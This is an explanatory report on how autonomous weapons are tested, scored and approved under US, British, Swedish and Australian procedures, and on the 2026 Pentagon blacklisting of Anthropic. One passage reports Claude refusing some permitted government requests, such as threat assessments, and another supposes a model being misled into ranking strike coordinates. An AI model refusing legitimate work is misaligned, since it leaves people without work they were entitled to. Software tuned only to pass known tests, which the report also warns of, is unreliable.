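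Some failures will also go unnoticed. If a drone mistakes a civilian car for a military one, its log may record a military vehicle destroyed, and the car may be too badly burned to show otherwise. People from outside the unit should therefore check a random sample of attacks using other evidence, such as satellite images and reports from local residents. If 1 percent of attacks are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong attack, but the checkers will find it only if they can recognise it.

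The more often an army checks its weapon's attacks, the sooner it will notice a new enemy tactic. Suppose the tactic raises the rate of wrong attacks to one in 20. If the army checks every attack, it has a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake within 59 attacks, about three of which will have been wrong. If it checks one in ten, it needs about 600 attacks to have the same chance, and about 30 of those will have been wrong. The army can see warning signs earlier if the weapon records how well each target matched its stored examples and whether its sensors agreed. It should decide beforehand what change in those records will lead it to suspend the weapon, since officers may hesitate to withdraw something that is helping them win.

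Every software change needs a retest, because a new version can fail where the old one worked. Engineers should rerun every case that has caused a failure, then add new cases that the developers haven't seen. If developers know all the test cases, they can tune the software to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. The new version can also run alongside the old one for a while without controlling the weapon, so people can examine every case where the two would have acted differently.

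### Rating whether the weapon is acceptable

Even a well-measured failure rate doesn't settle whether the weapon is acceptable. The Red Cross has recommended ruling out unpredictable autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree and only one risk factor among several. An unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. Blanchard and colleagues assess the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. A drone that behaves erratically is less dangerous with a small warhead over open sea than with a large one near a hospital.

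They then combine the severity of harm with its likelihood in a grid with ratings from negligible to extreme. They intend the grid as an illustration, and its scale would be much too coarse for weapons. Its lowest band covers every likelihood from 0 to 20 percent, so a weapon that causes major harm once in 1,000 uses and one that does so once in six are both rated "low". The rating also depends on whether the likelihood is measured per use or over many uses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per use is rated low, but over 500 uses the chance of at least one failure is 39 percent, which is rated high. An army that adopts such a grid should use much narrower bands and rate the likelihood of harm over all planned uses.

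A useful way to handle a changing battlefield is to adjust the risk rating for the quality of the evidence. A low probability based on weak evidence can be rated as serious as a higher one based on strong evidence. When the enemy changes tactics, evidence from old trials becomes weaker, so the rating should rise even before anything goes wrong.

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. In December 2024, DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations and promised that the work would be public (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said his team didn't know whether the goal was "even possible". The programme lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine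 autonomy*.

REBAR, the framework behind the drone simulation, appears to come from DARPA's ASIMOV programme. The paper credits DARPA without naming the programme, but the software company Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract with many of the same partners. REBAR breaks five Pentagon principles for AI, such as "reliable" and "governable", into 135 things a computer can check. Each check has a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, and the weapon's overall score combines the checks it passed.

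Oddly, a weapon can score higher by failing a check. In one of the paper's examples, a weapon faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. The score is the lowest difficulty among the checks passed, so a weapon that passes all three scores 30. If it fails only the easiest check, its score rises to 50, and a separate figure, the share of checks passed, drops from 100 to about 67 percent. The two numbers make sense together, but a general who sees only the score could prefer the worse performance.

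A check's difficulty is rated by its easiest condition, so a scene with light rain and thick fog can count as easy. This is a cautious way to credit a success, since passing proves little about hard conditions. But it makes failures harder to interpret, because the drone may have failed an "easy" scene that was hard in every respect but one.

UNSW (2025), an Australian university, also announced an ASIMOV contract. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, which the US Defense Department partly funded, three UNSW researchers (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) compared three ways of combining ethical scores. They invented data for an autonomous weapon in two scenarios. The first scored 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, while the second scored 8 and 10. A higher total means a stronger case for using the weapon in that scenario.

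| Source of the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Total for scenario 1 | Total for scenario 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Gap between those results and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of how informative each score is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The expert's expectations reverse the ranking, although the weapon and its behaviour are the same in every row. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement, but it is also a reason to distrust any single total. Their first method gives less weight to whatever varies little, including casualties, which stay high in every scenario. This is reasonable for choosing between scenarios, because equal casualties don't help to separate them, but it is a bad way to decide whether to use the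 weapon at all, since civilian deaths would count less the more consistently the weapon caused them.

A weapon could also score well under ASIMOV by faithfully carrying out a bad plan, because DARPA defines the values it measures as those that guide military personnel, with particular emphasis on following the commander's intent. Wood and colleagues point out that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. The rating should therefore specify the place, the targets and the limits on use along with the weapon.

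Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have a more modest method that doesn't produce a total score. They wrote the risks as questions, which officials can turn into testable contract requirements and commanders can use as a checklist before a mission. An army could use ASIMOV-style simulations to answer some of those questions, but it should reject a system that commits a serious breach, such as attacking someone who has surrendered, no matter how well it scores elsewhere.

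### Weapons that learn after fielding

A weapon that keeps learning in service may adapt to the enemy faster than engineers could update it, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that learning also makes it less predictable. Trial results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. If 500 weapons each learn from their own experience, they will soon be running 500 different untested versions.

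The enemy can also influence what autonomous weapons learn. Suppose it sends empty trucks with a red stripe past a group of drones for a week, until their software learns that striped trucks aren't worth attacking. It can then paint the stripe on trucks that carry missiles. The software can also make a worse mistake without the enemy planning it. If enemy troops often fire from white vans, the software may learn to treat all white vans as targets, including those driven by civilians.

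The safest rule is that a weapon may collect data in service but not change its own software. Engineers retrain the software elsewhere, test the new version and then release it to every weapon. Feldman and colleagues want users to be able to examine a change and confirm that it produces better behaviour, which is possible only if the software doesn't change again while they examine it.

If the enemy has started hiding among civilian cars, the old software may be the most dangerous version to keep using while a new one is tested. The army can respond without waiting for a retest by removing a target type, shrinking the search area or requiring approval for each attack, because these changes only reduce what the weapon may do on its own. But it should retest the software after any retraining, even if engineers only meant to teach it to spare one kind of car, because retraining can change how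 the software labels everything else. If the enemy changes tactics every month and each new version needs 3,000 trials, the army has to run about 100 a day, which a simulation can manage but a test range usually can't.

Some learning in service could still be acceptable. A drone might learn to fly with a damaged wing, as long as a separate monitor keeps it inside its area and time limits. But it should not learn in service how to recognise targets or how much evidence is enough to fire, because a monitor can't reliably catch mistakes in either.

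## How governments review and approve autonomous weapons

After tests show how often an autonomous weapon breaks its limits, someone must decide whether the result is good enough to use the weapon in war. The most detailed public procedure for that decision is probably the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. The directive sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not ban any class of them, as a Pentagon official said when the 2023 version came out, according to Breaking Defense. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

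### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. Software that assigns targets to armed drones may therefore not be covered, unless officials count it as part of a weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval, except certain defensive ones and non-lethal ones that attack only equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt unless the military intends to use them in an autonomous mode. A commander who wanted to let Anduril's Altius drone attack without its operator's final decision would therefore need approval first. The directive also requires programmes to record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, but no senior reviewer has to sign that record.

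If the patrol aircraft that guards a port against attack drones were American, its developers might claim the exemption for defending a base, because it attacks only equipment. But that exemption requires an operator who can stop an attack, and the aircraft is allowed to keep attacking for ten minutes after it loses its link. It also hunts up to 40 kilometres offshore, which may be too far to count as "local defense". It would therefore probably need senior approval. Its developers could strengthen their claim to the exemption by making it disarm as soon as the link fails, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link.

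Developers who are unsure can ask the working group, whose members come from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and from the military's Joint Staff.

### Two rounds of signatures

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest US military officer) must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

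Formal development begins fairly late, after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and completed a preliminary design, so a laboratory can build and test an autonomous weapon before senior officials approve it. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a commander can't avoid the second round of review by calling a weapon used in combat an experiment.

| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
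| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish an attack within its commander's intended limits, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator | Not listed again, though the general testing rules cover it |
| Enemy action | Test plans include it | Tests have assessed performance under it |
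| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards exist, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
| Correcting the software | Not listed | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A jammed weapon can't get input from an operator, so it has to stop any attack that runs past the intended time or area. A drone that has locked onto a target may still finish the attack after losing its link, as long as it stays within those limits.

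The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, but it gives no failure rate or number of trials. The standard sensibly rises with the harm a mistake could do. The directive also requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without published thresholds, one group of officials might accept a weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 50 uses, while another insists on once in 1,000. An army that copies this procedure should record the failure rate its officials accepted, the trials that supported it, and the enemy tactics tested.

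### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

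The standard doesn't require an operator to control the weapon constantly, approve each attack or even watch. A commander may exercise the judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. To help people judge well, the directive requires controls that show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, report the weapon's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and whoever authorises an attack must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

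There is a good argument for the flexible wording, since a gun that stops missiles seconds from a ship needs different supervision from a drone that searches a valley for hours. But officials who want to reject a weapon will find it hard to show that its level of human judgment is inappropriate. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which NDTV describes as a much stronger safeguard. Just Security considers that phrase equally ambiguous, and replacing "appropriate" with "meaningful" would not specify what each person involved must know.

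Reviewers could make the American standard much firmer by specifying what human judgment each weapon requires. For the patrol aircraft, they might require a duty officer to check shipping and flight plans before 22:00 and to stay ready to recall the aircraft while the link holds. These requirements would also help establish responsibility after a mistake. Just Security points out that if a swarm unlawfully attacks tanks that have left the formation its commander chose, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible.

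### Waivers and modified weapons

Any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards. A waiver removes only the senior review. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality checked, but the senior reviewers no longer have to check the quality of that work. An army should give any waiver a short expiry date, because commanders will ask for waivers in wartime, when the enemy adapts fastest.

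A modified version of a weapon needs both rounds of review again if it differs "substantially" from the approved version in any of five respects. The examples below are invented.

| What differs | Example for the patrol aircraft |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithms | A learned program replaces the matching of radar and infrared signatures |
| Mission | The aircraft escorts ships instead of guarding a port |
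| Environment | It patrols over the town instead of the sea |
| Targets | It may attack crewed helicopters |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | Engineers adapt it for an enemy that fits drones with false civilian transponders |

The rule on countermeasures has a gap because it covers modified versions of a weapon. If the enemy changes tactics and the weapon stays the same, the directive calls for monitoring and perhaps more tests, but it doesn't clearly require senior officials to review the weapon again. But an enemy that starts hiding its trucks in civilian traffic may make a weapon far more dangerous than a software update would. A new enemy tactic should therefore be enough to trigger a review.

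### The revision that Trump ordered

President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers AI suppliers. The Pentagon had apparently published no revision by early December, so the 2023 text remained the public rule.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could bring a major change in autonomous warfare policy. Trump's instructions could support looser or stricter rules. They neither keep nor abolish the senior review. They tell agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which officials could use to justify fewer signatures or wider exemptions. But they also require military AI to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". A strict reading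 would rule out a weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link, since nobody can monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could argue, though, that no correction is needed while the weapon stays within its limits.

Some of the new policy may never become public, because the memorandum ordered a classified annex. The memorandum also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Joe Biden and its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Congress had separately adopted a policy of requiring human action to carry out such decisions, which a presidential memorandum can't repeal.

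Congress should learn of any change to the directive even if the public doesn't, because one law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days. Another law requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

### A targeting doctrine and a new command

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests where Pentagon planners expect policy to go. Its chapter on the future predicts AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried.

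When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Trump had told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. These statements don't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. The official didn't say which decisions count as critical. Neither statement binds a weapons programme, and the directive that does bind it doesn't require a human in the loop.

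The doctrine is also more cautious than its most striking sentences suggest. It warns against relying on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them. On enemy AI, it repeats the common argument that a slower force will lose, which is true only in some fights. The new guidance on civilian harm came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking proposed targets against public maps and referring anything odd to a person.

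Autonomous Warfare Command raises a question about who submits weapons for review. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon wants it in initial operation by October 2027. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that a four-star officer would lead it. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the planners' memo, which Vincent obtained, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

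Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to develop and buy equipment. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing their weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for approval. The new command isn't on that list because it didn't exist in 2023. Its weapons would still need approval, but the revised directive should state who has to test and submit them. Otherwise the command, which has the strongest reason to field autonomous weapons quickly, could argue that those duties belong to someone else.

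### What the auditors found

A procedure also needs people to carry it out. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme for putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. The review counted 378 Pentagon uses of AI as of February. The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department about one project each, and these projects included software that recognises targets.

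According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR published by KJZZ, officials on six of the 10 projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the six tenets of responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after it was deployed. The office that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

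The finding that six projects had known risks is the least worrying, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The finding that three officials were unsure about monitoring is more worrying. If their projects are autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires a monitoring plan before fielding. But GAO chose the 10 projects, so its percentages may not hold for all 378, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding rules. The survey also didn't test how well senior review of autonomous weapons works.

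The audit does reveal a weakness in that review. Before approving a weapon that uses AI, the senior officials must verify that it is consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. But 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The officials may therefore be checking a weapon against guidance or tools that don't yet exist. A council meant to resolve such problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

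The armed services and agencies do most of the work of reviewing the 378 projects themselves, but the empty posts leave them with less expert help. In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its chief AI office, which contains the responsible-AI staff, under the research under secretary, one of the officials who approve weapons for development. The office had reported to the deputy secretary, who decides on waivers. Its experts may now find it harder to warn the deputy secretary against granting a waiver.

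The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing shortage and give the council a charter. By 22 October it had done neither, and its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being reorganised. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is a poor argument for a weapon whose mistakes kill people, though it may be true of software that sorts supply orders.

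### The legal review of new weapons

The American legal review resembles one that international law requires of most countries. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

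Lawyers reviewing a weapon usually ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The third question is much harder to answer for an autonomous weapon. Lawyers can assume that a soldier will aim a rifle, but an autonomous weapon aims itself, so they have to judge how well its software distinguishes a tank from a tractor. To do that, they need to know the test results and which enemy tricks the testers tried.

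The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets lawyers approve a weapon with conditions. They might accept the patrol aircraft over open sea but not over a town. Those conditions should go into the aircraft's range of acceptable behaviour, because a restriction recorded only in a legal file won't limit what the aircraft does. Even an unconditional approval doesn't make every attack lawful, because proportionality depends on who is near the target at the time, which lawyers can't know when they review the weapon years earlier.

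Article 36 covers more than the Pentagon's directive because its phrase "means or method of warfare" can include software that chooses targets for other weapons, even if nobody calls that software a weapon. But the article sets no review method, creates no inspectors and doesn't require states to publish anything, so each government reviews its own weapons and can keep the results private.

The reviewing lawyers therefore need some distance from the people who want the weapon. The counter-drone memo that Hegseth corrected in November 2026 raises a concern about that distance. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Commanders and officials must also tell that task force about delays in approving counter-drone weapons. The earlier version gave a deputy general counsel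 a role in both the legal reviews and the review before fielding, and the Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change. Nothing suggests that the task force has altered a review, but sending legal reviews straight to the general counsel would be safer.

### When the software changes after the review

Article 36 applies to new weapons, and states generally treat a major modification as a new weapon. That worked well enough when a modification meant a different warhead, but software can change faster than lawyers can review it. If engineers update a drone's software every two weeks and a legal review takes two months, they will release about four more versions before the lawyers approve one. The army must then use old software against an enemy that has since adapted, use software that nobody has reviewed, or decide that most updates are too small to need review.

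The last choice is reasonable for a change to a map display but dangerous for any retraining of the recognition software. The Pentagon's directive contains the same conflict, since it requires engineers to be able to reprogram AI weapons quickly but also requires new approval when the algorithms change substantially.

Governments would do better to approve limits that every later version must meet. Lawyers and senior officials could approve the patrol aircraft to attack three types of drone over a particular stretch of sea, as long as tests show that it attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 uses. Each update would have to pass the same tests and some new ones before entering service. The lawyers and officials would also review any update that adds a target type or a new area, and they would review the existing software again if the enemy adopted a tactic that the tests didn't cover.

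This would let engineers make routine corrections in days, but it makes the tests part of the legal decision. If the supplier writes them, the supplier in effect decides which versions are lawful to use. An independent test team should therefore be responsible for the tests, and the lawyers should check a few updates themselves. The approach also can't work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

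### Britain, Sweden and Australia

Britain keeps its Article 36 reviews confidential but has published a short guide to them. Military lawyers at a defence ministry centre in Shrivenham write the reviews and give advice at key points in a project. They also consider how the law may develop, which is useful for a weapon that could stay in service for 30 years.

In 2022 the British government added a policy specific to AI, which ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is as flexible as the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the British policy sounds stricter because it is worded as a ban. A minister could say that setting a weapon's area and targets before launch is enough human involvement. A British directive from 2024 also makes senior officers in the main parts of the defence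 ministry and armed forces responsible for overseeing the ethics of AI.

Sweden relies less on lawyers. Since 1974, a delegation that includes lawyers and military, medical and technical experts has reviewed projects to develop, buy or modify weapons. If a project has a legal problem, the delegation can press for a different design or for limits on how soldiers use the weapon. Technical experts are especially useful for reviewing autonomous weapons, because a lawyer alone may not notice that the data used to test a weapon includes no civilian trucks.

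Australia described its legal reviews to the Geneva expert talks in 2018, and a year later it set out a wider "system of control". The system spreads human control across a weapon's life, from design and testing through training and orders to checks after an attack. This suits autonomous weapons because a person may have no part in the final seconds of an attack. But each official may assume that another stage will catch a mistake. An army that adopts the system should make one named officer responsible for each limit, with one answering for the search area, for example, and another for the target list.

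| Country | Main public procedure | Most useful feature | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Senior approval before development and before fielding, plus legal reviews | Names the officials and lists what they must verify | No public failure rate, and a waiver with no expiry date |
| Britain | Review by military lawyers, plus a policy on AI | Rules out weapons without suitable human involvement | "Context-appropriate" has no fixed meaning |
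| Sweden | Review by a mixed group of experts | Combines legal, medical and technical knowledge | Not designed for frequent software updates |
| Australia | Legal review within a wider system of control | Covers a weapon's whole life | Responsibility may be spread too thinly |

### Russia, China and Israel

Russia and China have joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them. Neither has published a procedure as detailed as the American one. Russia has argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. That makes national reviews more important, since they are one of the main ways a state can apply existing law before it uses a weapon. But outsiders can't tell whether Russian lawyers reviewed the V2U, or what they concluded.

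China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and listed five features that define them. Among other things, such a weapon has no human control throughout, cannot be stopped, and learns on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. The definition appears to require all five features, so it would not cover a weapon that an operator can switch off, however badly that weapon recognised civilians. China hasn't publicly explained who decides whether a Chinese weapon fits the definition.

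Israel hasn't joined the protocol. Its officials have said that military lawyers review new weapons, but the government publishes little about how they do so or how they treat software updates. Secrecy doesn't prove that a state's reviews are poor, and the United States and Britain also keep their reviews of individual weapons secret. But those two countries publish their procedures, so a legislature or an auditor can ask whether officials followed them, while Russia, China and Israel give outsiders much less to check against.

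## What AI companies allow and who decides

Governments that approve autonomous weapons usually depend on private companies for the software, and some of these companies restrict how buyers may use it. In March 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, because of a dispute over two such restrictions. Claude is a large language model, so an army would be more likely to use it to assign targets from a headquarters than to steer a drone, but the first use needs limits as much as the second.

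### Five ways to limit use

| Means | Who can change it | Would it hold in combat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published policy | The company, at any time | No, unless a contract includes it |
| Contract terms | Both parties together, though the buyer can usually cancel | Only if the buyer obeys them |
| Training the model to refuse | The company, or a buyer able to retrain the model | Partly: it works without a radio link, but unpredictably |
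| Technical restrictions, such as filters | Whoever runs the computers | Yes on the company's servers, but not if the army can remove them |
| Withdrawal of service | The company, unless a law or contract prevents it | At once for an online service, slowly for software the army already holds |

A company can change its own published policy without outside approval. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

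A contract is firmer, but the company may not be able to tell whether the buyer is following it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this problem in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic couldn't see the military's requests to Claude and had no technical means to enforce the ban.

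AI companies can build limits into a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, but the model may also refuse tasks it should accept. Court records describe Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to a conservative commentary in PJ Media, *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The model may also carry out a task that its makers wanted it to refuse. For example, it may be asked to rank a list of coordinates without being told that a drone will attack the first one.

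Technical restrictions depend on who runs the computers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. The government version, Claude Gov, has only a monitor that scores requests for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

A company can decide the outcome of a battle by withholding a service. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite network to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with uncrewed boats. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in "a major act of war". Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov, because it couldn't alter or shut down the Pentagon's copy once it was running.

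### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons in place. That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

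On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

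Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier and that it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

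The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mostly about whether a contract should include Anthropic's bans on things the Pentagon said it had no plans to do. According to WFMD, an American radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He added that it didn't want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, though he acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

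On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

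Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation. In it, he claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, had become hostile in the press, and wanted to approve operational decisions. He later explained the last claim in a court declaration, writing that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was bad, because a crew with less than a minute to stop a missile can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

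### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the law treats as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a system so as to disrupt it |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |
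| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Lin relied heavily on what Anthropic could physically do to a deployed model. The model doesn't change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access, and argued that the company couldn't be trusted. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

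The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude, its theoretical ability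 to supply updates, and Claude's past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits better with the ordinary idea of a supply-chain attack, in which the buyer doesn't know what the supplier has done. The majority's reading could cover almost any AI company, since they all decide what their models will refuse. But the majority could also point to an unresolved contract dispute and actual refusals.

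Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it.

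Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of the interview, quotes him complaining that the company forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those bans would be much broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He may have meant Anthropic's stricter commercial terms, which could affect contractors that don't use Claude Gov. The same account, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

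### Reliability and principle

Amodei gave two kinds of reason for the restrictions, with different consequences. One concerned the models' reliability. In a January email he told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". The company believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. In its February statement, it also accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. If reliability is the reason for the restriction, Anthropic could lift it once models improve.

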